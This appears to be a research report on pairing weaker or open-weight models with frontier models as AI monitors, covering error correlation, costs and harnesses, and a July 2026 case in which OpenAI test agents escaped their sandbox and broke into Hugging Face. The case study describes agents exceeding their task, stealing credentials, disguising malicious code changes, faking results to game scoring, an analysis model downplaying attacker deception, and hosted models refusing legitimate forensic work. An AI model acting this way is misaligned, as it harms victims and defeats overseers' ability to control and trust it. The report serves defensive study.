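Adding the weaker model's alarms can make the defence worse if the staff can't check them all. Suppose they have time to check 110 alarms a day, which is enough for everything the best model flags, including nine of the ten attacks. If they instead pick 110 at random from both models' alarms, they check about a fifth of the total and find about two attacks. They can avoid this by checking the best model's alarms first and using any remaining time for the weaker model's. But if they begin to suspect the best model,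 they should reverse the order.

A fair comparison should also include the cheaper option of using only the best model and making it more sensitive. If the defender can handle 550 false alarms a day, this might catch as many attacks as the pair does, and it could easily be the better choice when q is zero. But it gives no protection when a flaw disables the best model, so the case for also paying for the weaker one depends mainly on q.

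In practice, false alarms may pile up faster than such calculations predict. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards for a language model, the stack refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard separately.

Voting would reduce the false alarms, but it would also let the weaker model overrule the stronger one. Ali tested this with ten open-weight models on 98 questions from digital-forensics challenges that required examining disk images and network recordings. When the weaker model had 40% of the vote, only seven of 45 pairs were more accurate than their stronger model alone, and accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average. The best pair gained slightly when the weaker model had so little weight that it could only break ties.

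The combination rule can also account for what each monitor reads. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested monitors that approve payments and found that a forged document could fool monitors of every model family that read it. Requiring approval from monitors with at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

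### How much real models' misses overlap

The calculations above depend on r, and there seem to be no published values for current models facing realistic attacks. Results from other tasks give a rough range.

A value of 0.9 for a second copy is reasonable. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities, and the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at about 0.9 on three of four data sets. Errors in answers from different models correlated at about 0.6. These correlations are between the sizes of errors, so they only loosely indicate whether two monitors would miss the same attack.

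In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) provide evidence closer to what a defender needs. They asked models to pick the better of two answers and recorded which pairs each model got wrong. Among frontier models from different companies, the errors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was higher among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, at 0.56. Between a frontier model and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07.

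The next table shows the formula's results with these correlations. The best model again catches 90% of attacks, and the second models' detection rates are still illustrative.

| Second model | Attacks it catches alone | r | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.0% |
| Copy of the best model | 90% | 0.90 | 9.1% |
| Rival flagship | 90% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Rival flagship | 90% | 0.42 | 4.8% |
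| Weaker model | 70% | 0.42 | 8.8% |
| Weaker model | 70% | 0.20 | 5.7% |
| Weaker model | 70% | 0.07 | 4.0% |

A rival company's flagship is a good second defender even though its errors overlap considerably with the best model's. A weaker model is a better choice only if its errors are much more independent.

The 0.07 correlation is probably too low for any open-weight model a defender would choose. The open-weight models in that comparison were small and old, such as Llama 3.1 8B. They picked the right answer 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so much of their independence came from random errors. Errors overlap more among stronger open-weight models. On a set of graduate-level questions, Ali found correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 among ten models with 20 to 31 billion parameters. The forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* correlated even more strongly, whereas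 the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found something similar among 24 open-weight monitors that looked for backdoors in code. The weak monitors disagreed largely because each made its own mistakes, and a partner descended from a different original model detected no more backdoors than a partner from the same line. Hossain and colleagues also found that more independence didn't guarantee better decisions. Adding five open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the independent evidence by their measure, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

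The figures from Kim and colleagues can't go into the formula, which requires how often two models are wrong on the same cases, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. But the link they found with accuracy suggests that r rises with ability, and Goel and colleagues found the same with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, and the difficulty of the questions didn't seem to explain much of this.

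If so, improving the weaker model may not help the pair catch more attacks. Suppose its detection rate rises from 70% to 85%, while r rises from 0.2 to 0.42. The share of attacks that both models miss then goes from 5.7% to 6.0%, even though the weaker model is now a much better substitute for the best one.

Each additional model also adds less than the one before. A common measure is the effective number of independent models, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number of models and r is their average correlation. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software packages and found a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. At r = 0.42, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.4. The effective number measures the statistical information in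 the models' combined answers and doesn't translate directly into attacks caught, but it is a reason to spend money on one or two very different models before adding several similar ones.

It is hard to tell from the outside which models make very different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

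Distillation can make models from different companies more alike. The student model learns to reproduce its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, so r should rise. Researchers generally take this for granted. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, and Jha counts a distilled model as part of its teacher's line. Neither measured the size of the effect. In the worst case, the student misses every attack its teacher misses and some others. Then r is at its maximum, and a defender who already runs the teacher gains nothing from adding the student. Pairing Claude Fable with Kimi K3 would carry this risk if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs.

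A defender can estimate r by planting attacks on its own systems, collecting the ones the best model misses, and counting how many of those the second model catches. This takes a fair number of attacks, since a model that catches 90% would miss only about 40 out of 400. A copy of the best model should design some of the attacks to get past itself, because a rogue system would use attacks of that kind.

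## Making up the gap with computing, tools and people

A defender can raise a weaker model's success rate by running it more often or for longer, giving it better software and information, or having experts work alongside it. All of this costs money, and no amount of extra computing gets a model past a step it can't do at all.

### Trying again

If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

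1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. On AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, and the best closed model did so in seven. With p = 0.1, twelve runs give 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. About twelve runs of Kimi K3 would therefore match one run of the best closed model. A defender could use this to test its own network: run all twelve at once on separate copies, then fix whatever any of them got through.

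Twelve runs is a rough estimate, because ten runs are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence. Reaching 70% would take three runs at the top of that range and about 475 at the bottom.

The runs also aren't independent in the way the formula requires, because they all come from one model with the same gaps in its knowledge. The model will be better at some networks than others, and whenever the success rate varies like this, putting the average into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its runs on half of all networks and never on the other half. Its average is still 10%, but twelve runs on each network would succeed at least once on only 47% of networks, and no number of runs would succeed on more than half.

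### Knowing which attempt worked

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model solved 82.9% of a set of maths problems at least once in 100 tries, and 98.4% at least once in 10,000. But majority voting and scoring answers with a second model, two common ways of picking the right answer without an automatic checker, stopped improving after about 100 tries.

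McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found a similar effect in recent frontier models. They let each model keep submitting new answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised the share solved by 25.2 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points without it. Even the lower figure is generous, because a question counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models work on real software projects, feedback made much less difference (gains of 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without), probably because a model can run the code to check whether it works.

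Defensive jobs also differ in whether a result can be checked. An exploit either works or doesn't, and a patch at least has to pass its tests, so repeated attempts suit both. There is no such check when a model reads a log and decides whether an event is suspicious. If the model reads each event twelve times and the defender accepts any alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1% could rise to as much as 11%.

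A live attack may not allow a second try. A monitor can read the same log entry twelve times, but once the defender locks an account or disconnects a machine, the intruder reacts and any second try starts from a different situation. If a rogue system has already copied itself to an outside computer, a better response an hour later will not help.

### When the success rate is zero

The formula gives zero for any number of attempts if p is zero. Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, so on that evidence repeated attempts would not help.

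But a score of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A model with a 2% chance on each flaw would fail all 41 about 44% of the time, and about 35 attempts at one flaw would give it an even chance of success. From the score alone, a defender can't tell whether the job would take 35 attempts or is impossible for the model.

McFadyen and colleagues have more direct evidence. They compared successive generations of models, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five long attempts. Newer models solved tasks more reliably and also reached tasks that older ones did not. On hacking puzzles, the gains in reach were concentrated on the harder tasks. A defender who uses an older model therefore loses the ability to do some tasks, and a few more attempts won't recover it.

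### Longer runs

A defender can also let the model keep working instead of starting again. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate on hacking tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is roughly five points per doubling, so reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens.

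The older models in that study gained less from a larger token budget than the newer ones did, so giving every model more tokens tends to widen the gap. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on the simulated network well before it had used its 100 million tokens, and concluded that it had probably reached the limit of its ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model but then stalled at step 11, so a good start doesn't show how far a model will get.

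Longer runs also help much more with some jobs than others. Nearly doubling the token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, from about 16 million to 30 million, raised scores by only 0.3 points. A defender using a weaker model to write patches would do better to let it test and resubmit its work a few times than to pay for a very long run.

One way to choose a token budget for each run is to find the one with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when runs are too short to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. No budget is worth paying for if the model never succeeds.

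### What a run costs

Open-weight models looked cheaper than closed ones when AISI compared them in July 2026. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

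The per-task figures leave out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed, so they show the saving only where the defender loses no capability. Other tasks should be compared by cost per success. At $6.12 against $15.17, GLM-5.2 is cheaper if it succeeds at least 40% as often as Opus 4.6 and its failures do no harm. On the simulated network, the $46 run got about as far as Opus 4.5, so it is a real saving over that model. It cost $39 less than Opus 4.6, but its attack stalled about a third of the way through.

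Prices have since moved in favour of the closed models. In August, DeepSeek raised its prices by as much as 1,100%, with the steepest rise for cached input at peak hours, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). Cached input is text that the model has already processed in a run, and providers charge much less for it than for new text. Its price matters a great deal here because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. With Opus 4.5, 100 million tokens of new text would have cost $500, at $5 per million. The bill was $85, so at least 92 million of the tokens must have been cached.

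The table uses this to estimate what a run of the same length would cost at more recent prices. For the newer Claude models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the estimates assume the same mix of cached input, new input and output as the $85 run. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (for GLM-5.2) and Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

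| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | about $77–81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | about $48–50 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $46 (AISI's estimate) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | about $31–34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | about $7–8 |
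| DeepSeek V4-Pro, other hours | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | about $3.40–4.10 |

Claude Opus 5.5, which shared the lead on hacking tests in October, now costs about as much per run as GLM-5.2 did in July. DeepSeek V4-Pro is still far cheaper than anything else in the table, but it was the weakest of the models AISI compared on the simulated network.

These estimates could be well off, because models use different amounts of text to do the same job. With the token mix of the Opus run, GLM-5.2 would have cost $32 to $35, so it must have written more or reused less to reach $46. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that this model also wrote more than most, producing 150 million output tokens on the firm's standard set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million. A defender should compare the total cost of a finished job rather than the price per token.

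Repeated runs can quickly use up any remaining savings. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 26 companies that offered Kimi K3 in October, one of which charged $0.22 per million cached tokens. At that price, twelve runs of 100 million tokens each would cost at least $264, more than three times the estimate for one run with Claude Fable 5.2.

### Better harnesses

The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the model. In the alert-sorting study by Tsegai and colleagues, having copies of GPT-4.1 check one another cut the share of missed attack alerts from at least 40% to 3.1%. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Niels Provos describes a harness that found previously unknown flaws in widely used software with Claude Opus 4.6, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. He argues that finding such flaws depends partly on the harness and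 doesn't require a frontier model.

A better harness can help anyone who has only a weaker model, but it usually helps the stronger model too, and sometimes helps it more. When Japan's AI Safety Institute corrected three settings in its ExploitBench harness, GLM-5.3's score rose more than tenfold and GLM-5.2's rose by a fifth. Comparing a weak model in a good harness with a strong model in a poor one shows how much the harness matters, but it doesn't show that the models are equally capable.

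A harness closes the gap completely only when the task is easy enough for both models to get close to the best possible result. This may explain the alert-sorting test, where the small Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1 once both had the improved harness. It is unclear whether better note-keeping would get GLM-5.2 past the point where it stalled on long attacks, but a defender could easily test this by changing the harness and repeating the run.

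### Source code, logs and experts

Defenders can also give a model information that an outside attacker lacks. In Semgrep's tests on the FreeBSD flaw, pointing a model to the faulty function made more difference than the choice of model, though someone first has to know where to look.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in which staff used frontier models, with several kinds of access, to attack a test copy of the institute's research platform. Reading the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of those flaws turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human effort, although it had seemed to need the least.

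The other two methods gave more conclusive results. In one, a model worked alone inside the test system, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. In the other, a security expert directed the model and approved each action. Both found an unexpected five-step route from an ordinary account to other users' data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Employing even one engineer for two weeks would cost several times that.

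Tokens were a small part of the cost, so a defender in AISI's position would save almost nothing by choosing a cheaper model, and would lose a lot if that model gave the defender's engineers more false reports to check. The exercise doesn't show how much an expert can improve a weaker model's results, because AISI used only frontier models and gave no success rates.

Experts can make up for a weak model when they have time to think and can understand what they are looking at. AISI's engineers could follow the five-step route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Experts help less when an attack is fast or thousands of alerts arrive at once. Inside knowledge is also a smaller advantage against a rogue system running inside the developer, since the system may be able to read the same code and logs.

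### A sample budget for a second model

Suppose a company already uses a frontier model for defence and wants to add GLM-5.2 as a second monitor on machines it rents. The model has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight Nvidia H200 chips together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. Akash Network, which rents out computing, gives a median price of $4.47 per hour for an H200 in August 2026. Running eight of them all year would cost about $313,000.

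Choosing a model takes testing. AISI's hacking tasks cost about $10 per run on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so testing two candidates on 96 tasks, five times each, would cost about $9,600. A broader test could plausibly cost a similar amount. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running one general benchmark suite in full cost $4,970 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 with Fable 5.

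The staff figures are assumptions. Each person costs the company $200,000 a year, including overheads, and works 1,800 hours. The company has 1,000 harmless events a day, and the illustrative false-alarm rates are the same as before (1% for the best model and 5% for the weaker one). The second model therefore adds about 45 false alarms a day, each of which takes five minutes to check.

| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
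|---|---|---|
| Hardware | eight H200 chips, rented all year | $313,000 |
| Test runs | two candidates, 96 tasks, five attempts each | $10,000 |
| Vetting | one person for three months, planting attacks and counting misses | $50,000 |
| Integration | one person for six months | $100,000 |
| Upkeep | a quarter of one person's time | $50,000 |
| Extra false alarms | 45 a day, five minutes each | $152,000 |
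| **Total** | | **$675,000** |

The total depends most on the number of false alarms. With 10,000 events a day instead of 1,000, checking them would take seven to eight full-time staff and cost about $1.5 million, bringing the total to about $2 million. A company of that size should spend more on the second model's precision before spending anything on its speed.

Hardware costs are easier to cut. If the company needs only 500 million tokens a day, it could pay a hosting provider about $84,000 a year at AISI's rate for GLM-5.2, although the monitor would then depend on someone else's servers. For simple alerts, it could use a small model such as Qwen3.5 9B, which fits on one older GPU. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $1.60 per hour for chips from 2020 to 2023, or about $14,000 a year for continuous use.

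The hardware could also cost much more. IntuitionLabs found that the largest cloud companies charged between $6.88 and $14.24 per chip per hour in September 2026. At those rates, eight chips would cost between $482,000 and $998,000 a year. The median price for the newest chips has also risen, from $2.12 per hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026 by Sarı's count.

A survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports the idea that running an open model is often harder than finding a good enough one. Of about 1,400 developers, 27% named computing costs as a challenge, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough. But probably few of these developers were defending against a capable attacker, and people who are may care more about performance.

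Whether $675,000 is worth paying depends on how many serious attacks the company expects and how much it trusts its best model. In the earlier example, adding a weaker model stopped about four more attacks in every hundred if the best model was sound, and about eleven more if there was a 10% chance that a shared flaw had disabled it. For a company that faces ten serious attacks a year, each extra attack stopped would cost about $1.6 million in the first case and $625,000 in the second. An AI developer or a large bank could justify either figure, because a single successful attack could cost it far more. A small hospital or a volunteer software project could not, and would have to share a monitor with others or rely on a hosted one.

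The company would need to spend about $160,000 of the total before any incident, on test runs, vetting and integration. It can rent chips within hours of discovering an intrusion, but learning which attacks a model misses takes much longer.

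## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the clearest real case of a defender using an open-weight model against rogue frontier agents. The defenders used the model, GLM-5.2, to work out what the agents had done. A separate system raised the first warnings, and people ended the intrusion.

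### The attackers and what they wanted

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must write a working exploit for a program with a known flaw. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Greenblatt and two METR researchers later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

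According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the research model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face was therefore defending against one of OpenAI's internal frontier models.

The agents were trying to pass their test. To prove it has exploited a program, an agent must retrieve secret text called a flag, but some programs can't be exploited through the flaw the task specifies. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

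Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything, but they expected the scoring software to read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Greenblatt and the METR researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

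Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, according to its technical timeline of 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company had to infer this motive from the agents' actions. Greenblatt and the METR researchers had better evidence because they could read the agents' reasoning, although OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact their report.

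The agents acted against their developer's wishes, and their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. Some experts still object to calling them rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system did what it was asked to do and cheated to get there. His objection is more useful as a warning against generalising too far from this case, since the agents weren't seeking lasting control.

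### From the first action to the last

The first recorded action came at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date | Recorded actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents got out of OpenAI's test environment |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Agents looked for ways into Hugging Face |
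| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's production machines |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents spread further, but many of their runs ended |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face cut off their access |

Most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents succeeded anyway because they quickly replaced failed attempts with new ones. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked machines). This happened over a weekend, so a defender who waited until Monday to read an alert would have seen it long after the agents gained that access.

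### Signals without an alarm

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals, and the company said in its first disclosure that this system flagged the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't name the model, so the case provides no evidence of how well a weaker model detects frontier agents.

Later accounts are less flattering. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but none of the alerts was rated severe enough, and nobody connected the signals while the attack was running. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. In both accounts, no urgent warning reached a person in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

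Part of the problem may have been how the company judged individual events. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, writes for the SANS Institute that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. A model that looked at many weak signals together might have noticed the pattern, and a stronger model might have done this better.

The security team ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting network access. It then replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure. The agents had left test code throughout the systems, and responders struggled to tell it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. They rebuilt any machine they had doubts about, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. This may have been a capability cost, since a better model could perhaps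 have identified the harmless code and saved some of the work. But rebuilding is also the safer choice when a mistake would leave an intruder inside.

The attack was already weakening by then. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Greenblatt and the METR researchers identified. The researchers don't know why so many stopped at once. Cutting off the remaining agents mattered because they were still getting into private code on 13 July, but Hugging Face never had to expel the attackers while the attack was at full strength.

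### Why the hosted models refused

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first tried frontier models hosted by other companies. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

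An attacker and an incident responder may send a model exactly the same text. The attacker might ask it to decode a malicious program in order to improve the program, while the responder asks in order to learn which passwords the program stole. The provider can't tell them apart from the request alone and needs to know who is asking. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

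Greenblatt and the METR researchers met the same obstacle inside OpenAI, although they were working at the company's invitation. Safeguards against hacking interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records until OpenAI gave them access without those safeguards.

GLM-5.2 has few such restrictions, which made it useful to Hugging Face but would also make it useful to criminals. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and risky biology, it refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

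### What GLM-5.2 did

Hugging Face ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Agents running on the model went through the action log, rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruders touched and separated real damage from decoys. By the company's own estimate, this took hours instead of the usual days. The detailed timeline came out two weeks after the attack ended.

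The decoding was probably the most valuable part, because a company can replace only the credentials it knows were leaked, and any it overlooks may let the attacker back in. The agents had split up, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the leaked secrets. GLM-5.2 helped the team reproduce the agents' encoding and recover the rest.

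Some outside evidence supports the reconstruction, as OpenAI and Hugging Face started from opposite ends of the attack and found the same details. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had saved, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents used for storage.

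GLM-5.2 had a large advantage, though, because while pushing the intruders out, the security team recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. A careful attacker would try to delete or falsify such records. These agents had begun to experiment with this, and about 7% of the transcripts that Greenblatt and the METR researchers studied contained faked results or disguised commands. All the examples they found were small tests meant to fool the scoring software rather than people.

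The case shows that a model some months behind the frontier can explain an attack by stronger models when it has good records, but not that it could stop such an attack in progress. Nobody has published a frontier model's results on the same logs, so it is unclear what GLM-5.2 missed.

### When a frontier model investigated

The METR investigation shows what can go wrong with a stronger model that is closer to the attackers. Greenblatt and the METR researchers used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not have done the work in time without it, but its judgement was poor. It once left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time.

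GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first summary had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved the change.

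Greenblatt and the METR researchers found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected it. The same model had taken part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been active on the agents' message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The model's involvement is a good reason to have another developer's model read the evidence, even a weaker one. GLM-5.2's job at Hugging Face was different and much smaller, so it doesn't show whether that model would have given a fairer account. An investigator could test this by giving both models the same transcripts and having people check a sample of their summaries.

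### Would a stronger defender have stopped them sooner?

OpenAI's record suggests that access to a strong model isn't enough. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, they found that agents had taken over an internal server. They took the server offline, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI didn't detect the July attackers' activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut them off, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

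OpenAI's auto-review system, which was not in use during the incident, might have helped. It has a second model check an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested, but OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. The system also checks the commands that agents issue, whereas Hugging Face saw only the traces they left on its machines. The result therefore supports monitoring agents at the source more than it supports giving a victim a stronger model.

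The time a victim needs to stop an attack is the sum of the time until a system flags it, the time until a person responds to the alert, and the time that person needs to cut the attacker off. A better model mainly shortens the first. If the three stages hypothetically took six, 30 and four hours, the total would be 40 hours. A stronger model that flagged the attack after one hour would reduce the total to 35 hours. Keeping the old model but having someone respond to the alert within ten minutes would reduce it to just over ten hours. Only the second change would be fast enough to stop agents that need 13 hours to take over several clusters.

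Hugging Face could measure how much the choice of model mattered by replaying its security signals from 9 to 13 July in their original order. It would give them, with the same instructions, to the model it was using at the time, to GLM-5.2 and to a frontier model without safeguards. It would also run each model on signals from several ordinary weeks and set all three to the same false-alarm rate. If the frontier model raised an urgent alarm hours before the others, and early enough for staff to act, a stronger defender would probably have stopped the agents sooner. If all three raised it at about the same time, the delay was organisational. The weak signals from the first two days would be the most informative.

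Existing studies give only indirect evidence. Tech Trenches cites two of them. *Beyond Success Rate* found that extra computation improved models' results on hacking puzzles but helped much less with defensive investigations, where careful use of tools and logs mattered more. OpenSec, a February 2026 test, had four frontier models respond to incidents while reading hostile text. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but GPT-5.2 took containment measures in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. Both models are now old, but the results suggest that a responder with the power to shut systems down needs restraint as well as skill.

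Some improvements to detection hardly depend on the model. The post-mortem that Lee co-wrote recommends planting fake credentials and machines throughout a network, because AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones. No legitimate user has a reason to touch the fakes, so even a simple program can raise a serious alarm whenever something does.

### The dispute over the lesson

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, sees the incident as an argument for openness. According to The Next Web, he said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and in OpenAI's statement he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere." The programmer Willison (2026) called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, adds that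 a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused to help. He also wants tests of defensive value that draw on working security staff's experience.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

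Other critics doubt that many organisations could do what Hugging Face did. As Tech Trenches points out, the company's business is hosting models, and it already had the chips and engineers to put a new one into service during an emergency. Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion, and a company that doesn't know it has been attacked can't benefit from an open-weight model for forensic work. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed.

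A third group thinks the AI models matter less than the headlines suggest. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating systems that run code and limiting what each credential can do. Hugging Face partly agrees. It said the weaknesses were familiar and a capable human could also have found them, but that the attack's speed and scale set it apart.

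Delangue's claim goes further than the evidence, because GLM-5.2 didn't stop even this one attack. Other defenders can copy the preparation by choosing a model they can run themselves and testing it before they need it. Papadatos's argument is weaker in this case than it is for human criminals, since the attackers ran on closed models and didn't need GLM-5.2.

A hosted frontier model with its safeguards lifted might have done the forensic work as well or better, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders after the incident. But when Hugging Face began investigating, it didn't know which model had carried out the attack. If it had already had that access, it could have sent its evidence to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had broken in.

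## Models that defenders cannot use

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Analysts measure how far open-weight models lag behind models that outsiders can test, so their figures don't account for attackers with unreleased models. Any outside defender facing such an attacker is further behind than the published figures suggest, even with the best public model.

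Being unable to use a stronger model hurts the defence as a whole, but it matters less for the choice between models, because a defender who could never have used the stronger model loses nothing by choosing a different one.

### How long developers keep a model to themselves

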